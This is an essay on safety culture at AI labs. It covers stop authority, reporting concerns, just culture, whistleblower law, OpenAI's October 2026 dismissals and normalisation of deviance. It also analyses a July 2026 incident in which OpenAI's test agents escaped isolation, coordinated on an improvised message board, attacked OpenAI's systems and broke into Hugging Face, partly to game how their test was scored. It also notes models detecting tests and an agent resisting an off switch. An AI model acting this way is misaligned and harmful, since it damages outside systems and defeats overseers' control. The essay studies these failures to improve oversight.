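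Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. A promise to stop would be more credible if the company specified which test results would trigger a stop, just as an error budget sets how many minutes of downtime will halt new releases.

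Amodei now wants legislation that would bind his rivals as well. One proposal would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. A careful company could then slow down without losing ground to domestic rivals, although foreign developers could still gain on all of them. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much longer it is willing to wait when its competitors have to wait too.

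## Reporting concerns and stopping work

A rule that a failed test will halt a training run works only if the person who sees the failure reports it to someone who can stop the run. A research group should therefore decide, before a dispute arises, how members raise a concern, who receives it, how soon that person responds, who may stop the work, and how the group protects whoever spoke up. A laboratory of six people can put this on one page.

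OpenAI's experience shows what can go wrong even when people speak up. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). If it is accurate, the warning reached people who had the power to act but also had a launch schedule to protect.

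### Raising a concern and getting an answer

A researcher can report a concern under her name or anonymously. If she gives her name, the recipient can ask what she saw and how to reproduce it, which helps when the concern is still vague. Some testers thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off but never explicitly flagged sycophancy, so a reporting form should accept "something looks wrong and I don't know why". Anonymity helps protect people who distrust their managers, but if only two people maintain a data filter, colleagues can easily guess who reported a problem with it. A larger organisation can give each anonymous reporter a code to log back in and answer questions.

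A researcher's supervisor is usually the best person to tell about a concern, because he understands the work and may be able to fix the problem the same afternoon. But he may also have set the deadline or be too sure of the system. Kroll and colleagues describe how overconfidence led people to systematically discount incidents involving the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. A group therefore needs a second person to receive reports, outside the line of management. In a company this could be a safety officer who reports to the board, and in a university it could be a professor who is not an author on the paper. An outsider will take longer to understand the problem, so most reports should still go to the supervisor, but nobody should have to justify going around him.

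How quickly the recipient should answer a concern depends on what is about to happen. EU law gives organisations seven days to acknowledge a whistleblower's report and generally three months to say what they have done about it. That may suit an inquiry into misconduct, but a training run could finish before the acknowledgement arrives. A group might promise an answer within an hour for a live run, before the release meeting for a planned release, and within two weeks for anything else. The answer should give the decision and the reason for it, since a researcher who hears nothing will probably assume nobody read her report.

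### Who may stop the work

Stop authority is the recognised right of a person or role to halt a training run, experiment or release. Toyota gives a version of it to every assembly-line worker. A worker who spots a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes over, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time.

Letting anyone pause a training run makes sense mainly because a false alarm wastes much less money than a fault nobody acts on. Suppose the hardware costs $10,000 an hour. Pausing for two hours to check a worry wastes $20,000. If the worry is justified and nobody acts until the run ends three days later, the group wastes 72 hours, or $720,000. Pausing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 20,000 ÷ 720,000, or about 3%, and possible harm to outsiders lowers that threshold. Researchers would be right to pause even if 19 out of 20 worries came to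 nothing. If a leader complains about each false alarm, staff will soon wait until they are certain before they pause a run.

Restarting a run needs a stricter rule than stopping it, because the person who owns the run will want to resume it. The group could require her to get the agreement of one colleague who has looked at the evidence. The head of the group can keep the authority to cancel a run altogether.

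Releases are harder to stop, because a delay may last weeks and affect many people. A safety reviewer can have either a veto or an advisory role. A veto holds even when everyone else wants to launch, but the reviewer may hesitate to use it because it is so drastic, and her colleagues may leave safety entirely to her. If she only advises, the leader remains responsible for the decision and can consider the other effects of a delay, but he can ignore her advice. A compromise is to let him overrule her only if he gives his reasons in writing, and to send both her written advice and his reasons to the board or the whole laboratory. This works badly if the board never reads them.

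Governments also have to decide who can stop work and on what grounds. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving a hostile administration wide discretion. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that stopping a company would not depend on one official. A laboratory should probably also let more than one person stop a dangerous run, so that the run doesn't continue just because a safety reviewer is away.

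### Honest error, risky habit and recklessness

A group that protects people who report concerns also needs to decide how to treat people who report their own mistakes. Reason's just culture allows both forgiveness and punishment, so the group needs a way to choose between them. The usual test, which the safety consultant David Marx popularised in health care, depends on what the person intended and knew. An honest error is something she did not mean to do. A risky habit is a shortcut she chose without recognising the danger, or while believing the danger was justified. Recklessness is going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk.

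Suppose a researcher launches a run with the wrong permissions, so that an experimental model can change a hospital partner's records when it should only be able to read them.

| Judgement | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | She picked the wrong profile from a menu in which two had nearly the same name | Support her, rename the profiles and make the read-only one the default |
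| Risky habit | She used the administrator profile because it avoids error messages, as most of her team does | Coach the whole team and fix whatever causes the error messages |
| Recklessness | A colleague warned her that the model could alter live records, and she launched anyway to save an hour | Sanction her, and ask why the system allowed the launch |

The test excludes the amount of damage by design. If the group punishes an honest error only when the model deletes something, researchers learn to keep quiet about errors that did no damage, which are the least harmful ones to learn from. A second check is whether a few competent colleagues would have done the same thing in the researcher's position. If so, the problem is probably in the working conditions.

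The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has objected that who draws these lines matters more than where they fall. A manager who pressed for the launch has an interest in calling the researcher reckless, because otherwise people might look at the deadline he set. Somebody without a stake in the project should therefore make the judgement, after telling her what she is accused of and hearing her answer. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally presuming that people running a system act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. The presumption could be wrong in a particular case, but it puts the burden of proof on the person alleging recklessness.

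### Why more reports can be good news

A 1996 study by Amy Edmondson found that more drug errors were detected per patient-day in hospital units with better leadership, the opposite of what she had expected. Medical investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reviewing patients' charts and talking to staff. Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, separately surveyed the staff about their teams and managers. The number of errors detected per 1,000 patient-days varied about tenfold between units.

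She suspected that those units were more willing to discuss errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. He ranked the units by openness, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the less open units, nurses described managers who blamed people for mistakes. The study shows that a count of reported errors can be badly misleading, but not that patients were safer under good leaders, because the sample was only eight units and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them.

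Edmondson tested the underlying idea on a larger scale in 1999, with 51 teams at an office furniture company. She measured psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and raise concerns without punishment or humiliation. Her seven survey items included one on whether teammates hold a mistake against the person who made it. People outside each team rated its performance. Members of psychologically safer teams more often asked for feedback and talked about errors, and these habits accounted for much of the link between safety and performance. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict these habits once she controlled for psychological safety. However, she surveyed the teams at only one point in time, so the link may arise partly because success makes a team feel safe.

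Both studies imply that a leader should expect more reports when people report a larger share of their mistakes. Suppose the members of a laboratory make 40 mistakes in a quarter and report 25% of them, or 10. After the leader starts thanking people for reports and fixing the causes of mistakes, they make 30 mistakes and report 60%, or 18. Reports have risen by 80% even though mistakes have fallen by 25%. If the members' bonus depended on having fewer incident reports, they would lose it despite making fewer mistakes and reporting more of them.

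Reports can also rise because the work has become more dangerous. To tell the difference, the leader can compare them with a measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to speak up, such as automatic logs of runs launched with the wrong permissions. If the logs show fewer of these runs while people report more of them, she has good reason to think people have become more willing to report problems.

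### Appointed critics and real ones

Some leaders ask a member to play devil's advocate so that they don't have to wait for someone to volunteer criticism. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared this technique with real dissent in an experiment they published in 2001. Groups with a member who sincerely held a minority view came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. This held for all three versions of the role they tested. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the view they already held.

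A plausible explanation is that people take a critic more seriously when they think she means what she says, and they know an appointed critic will stop objecting when the meeting ends. The experiments used short laboratory tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a team that has worked together for years. They don't show that appointed critics are useless, and having one is probably better than having none when everybody agrees.

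Before a release meeting, a leader can ask each member to privately write down the strongest reason to delay the release. If two people have doubts about the same test, she can give them the first half-hour of the meeting. She will get honest answers only if earlier dissenters still have good projects and references.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because few people will risk most of their savings to find out whether a company is bluffing.

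Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He later told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

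In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* describes it as a call for a way for employees to act if a frontier laboratory endangers safety. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Companies have good reason to resist this, because the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed. The signatories defended the request in the letter, arguing that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them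 were not yet regulated.

Such warnings were easy to doubt in 2024 because they concerned harm that had not happened. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who give early warnings, but found the argument for AI safety "a bit tedious" at a time when the damage done by language models had been mostly amusing. That complaint looks dated since the attack on Hugging Face. The attack does not prove every warning right, but it suggests that a reporting channel should accept predictions as well as complaints about broken rules.

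### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to what the letter asked for. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors every quarter.

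Retaliation is often hard to prove because an employer can nearly always find some other fault with the employee. SB 53 makes it easier. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the Act protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists or independent safety organisations, or cover many employees whose jobs have nothing to do with assessing risk.

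The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, and has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. If someone reports a breach and is then treated badly, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive also protects people who go public in limited cases, such as when there is imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. However, it deals with breaches of law, so it gives little help to someone worried about a dangerous but legal experiment. It also works through the national law of member states, so it is far less useful to researchers outside the EU.

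Written rules don't show whether people trust a reporting channel. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The following year OpenAI was at the centre of the field's most public dispute over reporting.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had argued for preserving the chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model, and Wang had campaigned for slower AI development.

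The fullest account of OpenAI's firing of three researchers is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

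The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Their work also involved talking to outsiders. METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to the team working with METR. Balesni says he was authorised to discuss safety proposals with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the one he shared.

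They also say that the company gave them different reasons and put none in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Korbak was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, while Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access long before, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

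OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three employees it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company's spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved app but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns, and a research leader's memo said the company strongly agreed with the recommendations the three made afterwards.

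OpenAI's position has some basis. A company with valuable designs has to investigate leaks, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check later what somebody shared. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish personnel evidence. But its public statements are too vague for outsiders to apply the just-culture test. Under that test, dismissal would be an ordinary response if the researchers knowingly passed on secret designs, but coaching and a clearer rule would be the right response if they used an unapproved app that colleagues also used. Korbak says disappearing messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley.

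An earlier firing also makes people less willing to trust OpenAI. The company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claimed he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, which thezvi finds credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That precedent makes the researchers' account somewhat more believable, but it doesn't establish what happened in 2026. Balesni himself said that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

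A dismissal can have a chilling effect whatever OpenAI's motive, because employees act on what they believe could happen to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that sudden dismissal for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier leaves everyone guessing what is allowed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, and frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm his account publicly. An anonymous staff survey by an outside body would be much better evidence.

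The letter also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Later in October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test models for dangerous behaviour. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined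 to confirm something, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet.

These rules may protect trade secrets, but they also mean that an employee who isn't on the list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's assessors without her employer finding out. Anthropic's agreement with METR restricts topics, and the company tells employees that they should share information with METR's staff except in listed categories such as model architectures. A rule like this can protect a secret design and still let any employee say that a test was rushed.

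## Learning from incidents and near misses

After someone reports a problem, the group has to decide what it means. If it did no damage, people can easily conclude that it was harmless, and they will worry less the next time it happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a standard because nothing bad has yet followed. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

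### What the Challenger engineers knew

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The engineers' original standard was that hot gas should never damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, openly measured the damage, ran tests, and concluded that the joint would still seal, partly because a second ring backed up the first.

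From then on, engineers expected some erosion, and they compared new damage with the worst they had already accepted instead of with the original standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, gave an example. After one flight, a ring was found eroded to a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only at three times that depth, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

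*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that each safe shuttle landing made the next launch easier to approve. But a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, after 24 safe ones. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, or one in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, so NASA's record was quite compatible with a risk that high.

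On the night before the Challenger launch, with the forecast below freezing, Morton Thiokol's engineers argued on a conference call that the cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. The rings had been seriously damaged on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers pointed out that rings had also been damaged on a warm-weather flight, and the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the objection. Barkett and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but now those urging caution had to show that it was unsafe.

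The people on the call had compared only the flights with damaged rings, so they didn't realise how strong the evidence linking ring damage to cold was. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Following procedure did not help, because each anomaly NASA accepted became a precedent for accepting the next. Before every flight, staff had to report anomalies and explain why it was safe to fly anyway, and they could cite that explanation at the next review. In 1985 a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. Vaughan concluded that the managers were mostly obeying NASA's rules and sincerely thought the launch was safe. She rejected the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly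 trade safety for some other gain.

The same thing can happen in a laboratory. Suppose a group decides that a model may give harmful answers to at most 1% of test prompts. One model scores 1.3%, and the group releases it because the deadline is close. Nobody complains. The next scores 1.6%, which is only slightly worse than the last. If this continues, the fifth model is at 2.5%, although nobody decided to accept two and a half times the original limit. The group leader can make the drift visible by plotting every result against the original limit and asking anyone who wants to raise the limit to write down what new evidence justifies it. The fact that nothing went wrong last time should not count as evidence.

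### Do AI developers drift in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four are also at work in companies that train frontier models.

Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, and it makes safety work look like a source of delay. Earlier success gives false assurance when a developer treats a good benchmark score and an uneventful release as proof that the model and the tests were sound. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, means that an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. For example, a safety team can document a finding thoroughly without the launch team ever discussing it. Independent oversight erodes when the regulator relies on the people it regulates. Boeing's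 own employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI developers mostly write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

The comparison has several weak points, most of which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose famous disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Many organisations probably drift for years and then correct themselves, and these cases are rarely written about. The evidence from AI companies, such as resignations and rewritten safety policies, also fits the more favourable explanation that the companies are learning under difficult conditions.

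Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company's policy changes should follow new safety information if it is learning, and its competitors' moves if it is drifting. By this test, Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause looks like drift, since the company justified the change by what less careful rivals might do. OpenAI's August 2026 decision to rewrite its main safety policy looks more like learning, since it came after a serious incident and new test results. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and a company can easily give a safety reason for a commercial change.

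Another difficulty is that a strange answer from a model may be a warning or just noise, whereas engineers could measure an O-ring. NASA also had a written standard, while AI developers often write theirs as they go, so a practice can be dangerous without breaking any standard. Some of their standards are clear, however, such as the rule that a model under test must not reach the internet. In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw models break that rule weeks before anyone outside the company was harmed.

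### How to review an incident

Groups that want to catch drift need a routine for examining what went wrong, including near misses. Many software companies use a blameless review, on the assumption that people will describe their decisions honestly only if nobody uses what they say against them. If someone seems to have acted recklessly, someone other than the reviewer should investigate that separately, under the group's just-culture rules. The review has five steps.

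1. **Secure the record.** Someone copies the logs, model versions and chat messages before any automatic deletion. Everyone involved writes down what they remember before comparing notes.
2. **Build a timeline.** It shows what each person knew at each moment, leaving out what became obvious later. It includes the times when somebody noticed a problem and decided to carry on.
3. **List the contributing factors.** "The engineer misread the alert" is where the questions start. The reviewers ask why the alert was easy to misread, why only one person received it, and why the work could continue without an answer.
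4. **Choose changes that do not depend on people being more careful.** Removing the hazard is best, and an automatic barrier is next best. A reminder email is the weakest, because people will forget it by the next deadline.
5. **Check later that the changes were made.** Each change gets an owner and a date, and someone then deliberately recreates the fault to see whether the new barrier holds.

A full review of a serious incident can take weeks, but a near miss in a small laboratory may need only half an hour and a one-page write-up.

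### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for trying these steps because OpenAI published a lot about it. To measure how well its models could hack software, OpenAI ran agents (models that act on their own, using software tools) in isolated test environments with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their test.

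Wijk and Cotra of METR, with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read, or had AI tools read, about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. It gave them free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the work, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

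Their report provides valuable evidence about the agents but almost none about the company. OpenAI's response, its planned fixes and the earlier events during training were outside the report's scope, so most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

The dates in the timeline below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

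| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from a training run that should have had no access | Around this date, an internal OpenAI team noticed this and some use of the message board |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | Responders to an alert traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
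| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared software server until it failed | Security staff found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and got online again | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
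| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main delay was in recognising the importance of things that OpenAI's staff had already seen. Someone at the company had seen agents reach the internet about 46 days before the attack began, and on-call staff knew about the message board 14 days before it. Once the attack was under way, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. It then told the public quickly, within about a day. Hugging Face had found the attack first and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

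OpenAI's staff assumed that the isolated environments would hold because they had tested them, and this made other protections seem less necessary. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Staff must also decide what to do after an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue after the one on 27 June.

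A team at the company had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, yet the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the incident as an ordinary security fault, repaired the server and let the tests restart two days later. This failure to pass on information is very close to what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy.

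The test gave the agents a reason to look for ways around it. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some tasks were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Removing the unsolvable tasks, or giving agents credit for reporting them, would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.

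Staffing may also have mattered. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday two weeks later. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing, but a reviewer would ask who else was available when the on-call staff made their decision. Agents can do a lot of damage over a weekend. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work inside its systems within 13 hours.

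Pressure to release models on time is harder to assess. The two employees emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring, and the company added no security measures in response, according to a New York Times passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, compares this to the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank that became a symbol of manufacturers putting profit before lives. That is the amoral-calculator explanation, but the executives may instead have believed, as NASA's managers did, that a system with no disaster so far was safe enough. Their reported reply, that the tests had to move fast, is consistent with both explanations.

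To decide whether OpenAI had normalised the agents' behaviour, an investigator would need to know why the on-call staff thought the test could safely continue. They may have seen so many agents misbehave that one more case looked routine, or they may have lacked the authority to stop an expensive run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. A company has good reason not to name the on-call staff, but it could describe what they knew and what they expected to happen.

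OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day. It said it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the early signs. METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would address them. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

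### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI responded immediately by pausing some research in which models could run code or use the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and postponed its largest planned run of this kind. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI attributed the tighter rules both to the incident and to its preparations for Astra, which the company thought might have crossed its critical threshold for hacking ability.

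A pause gives engineers time, but the lasting changes matter more. OpenAI now requires the monitoring software on all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Responders have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA had imposed on the Challenger engineers. Under it, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. The rule still relies on tired people making a decision at night, so OpenAI was also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

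The last step of a review is to check whether the changes worked, and a later incident tested OpenAI's. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, so the isolation was still incomplete two months after the attack. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. In June, by contrast, staff had let a test continue after a similar sign. The change is some of the better public evidence that OpenAI learned something, though the company may have reacted differently only because it was now under public scrutiny.

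OpenAI has since built a central control that it says can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Research teams therefore don't have to build their own off switch, which is the kind of change step four requires. Only OpenAI has reported the 35-second figure, but an outside assessor could test it in an afternoon.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more general procedure that divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It no longer wants to train frontier models with live internet access, and it uses teams of its own strongest models to look for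 ways out of the isolated environments.

This resembles the recommendation by Barkett and colleagues to make each step forward depend on new evidence of safety, whatever happened with earlier models. A stage review could turn into another flight readiness review if each one just cites the last. Barkett and colleagues also want the people who can stop a release to be independent of those who want to ship it, and here OpenAI's procedure is weaker. The company makes the decisions, an internal group of safety leaders may review them, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. In a later proposal for the whole industry, Altman and Brockman wrote that companies should show their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom, they left open how anyone would enforce this.

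In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests, as Axios reported. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces Anthropic's cases to misconfigured tests, the earliest from April. The company disclosed the cases about three months after that. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

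Anthropic announced its cases only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If that disclosure led Anthropic to check its own logs, it is a good argument for sharing incidents between companies. It is also a reason to distrust a clean record, since a laboratory with no recorded cases of a model reaching the internet by mistake may have excellent barriers or may never have looked for such cases.

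### Robinson's case against releasing first and fixing later

David Robinson, who also led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety policy, thinks repairs of this kind do not go deep enough. In his October 2026 Atlantic essay, he argued that the company's mistakes were typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" there, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. If he is right, fixing every fault that led to the July incident will not stop the same habits from producing new ones.

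He mainly criticized iterative deployment, in which developers release a system, watch how people use it, and strengthen the safeguards as problems emerge. He thought this was no longer good enough for systems as powerful as today's. His evidence included the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which an emergency off switch failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware. He wanted frontier developers to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection and slow, careful planning that one person's error could not cause a disaster.

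Robinson makes two specific demands in the long extracts from his essay that Mowshowitz reproduced. He wants companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, because in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe. He also says that before building much more capable systems, companies need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. Better tests alone won't settle this, because models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

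People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports a company spokesperson's reply that OpenAI makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI did pause, but mostly after incidents, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism correct and said that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

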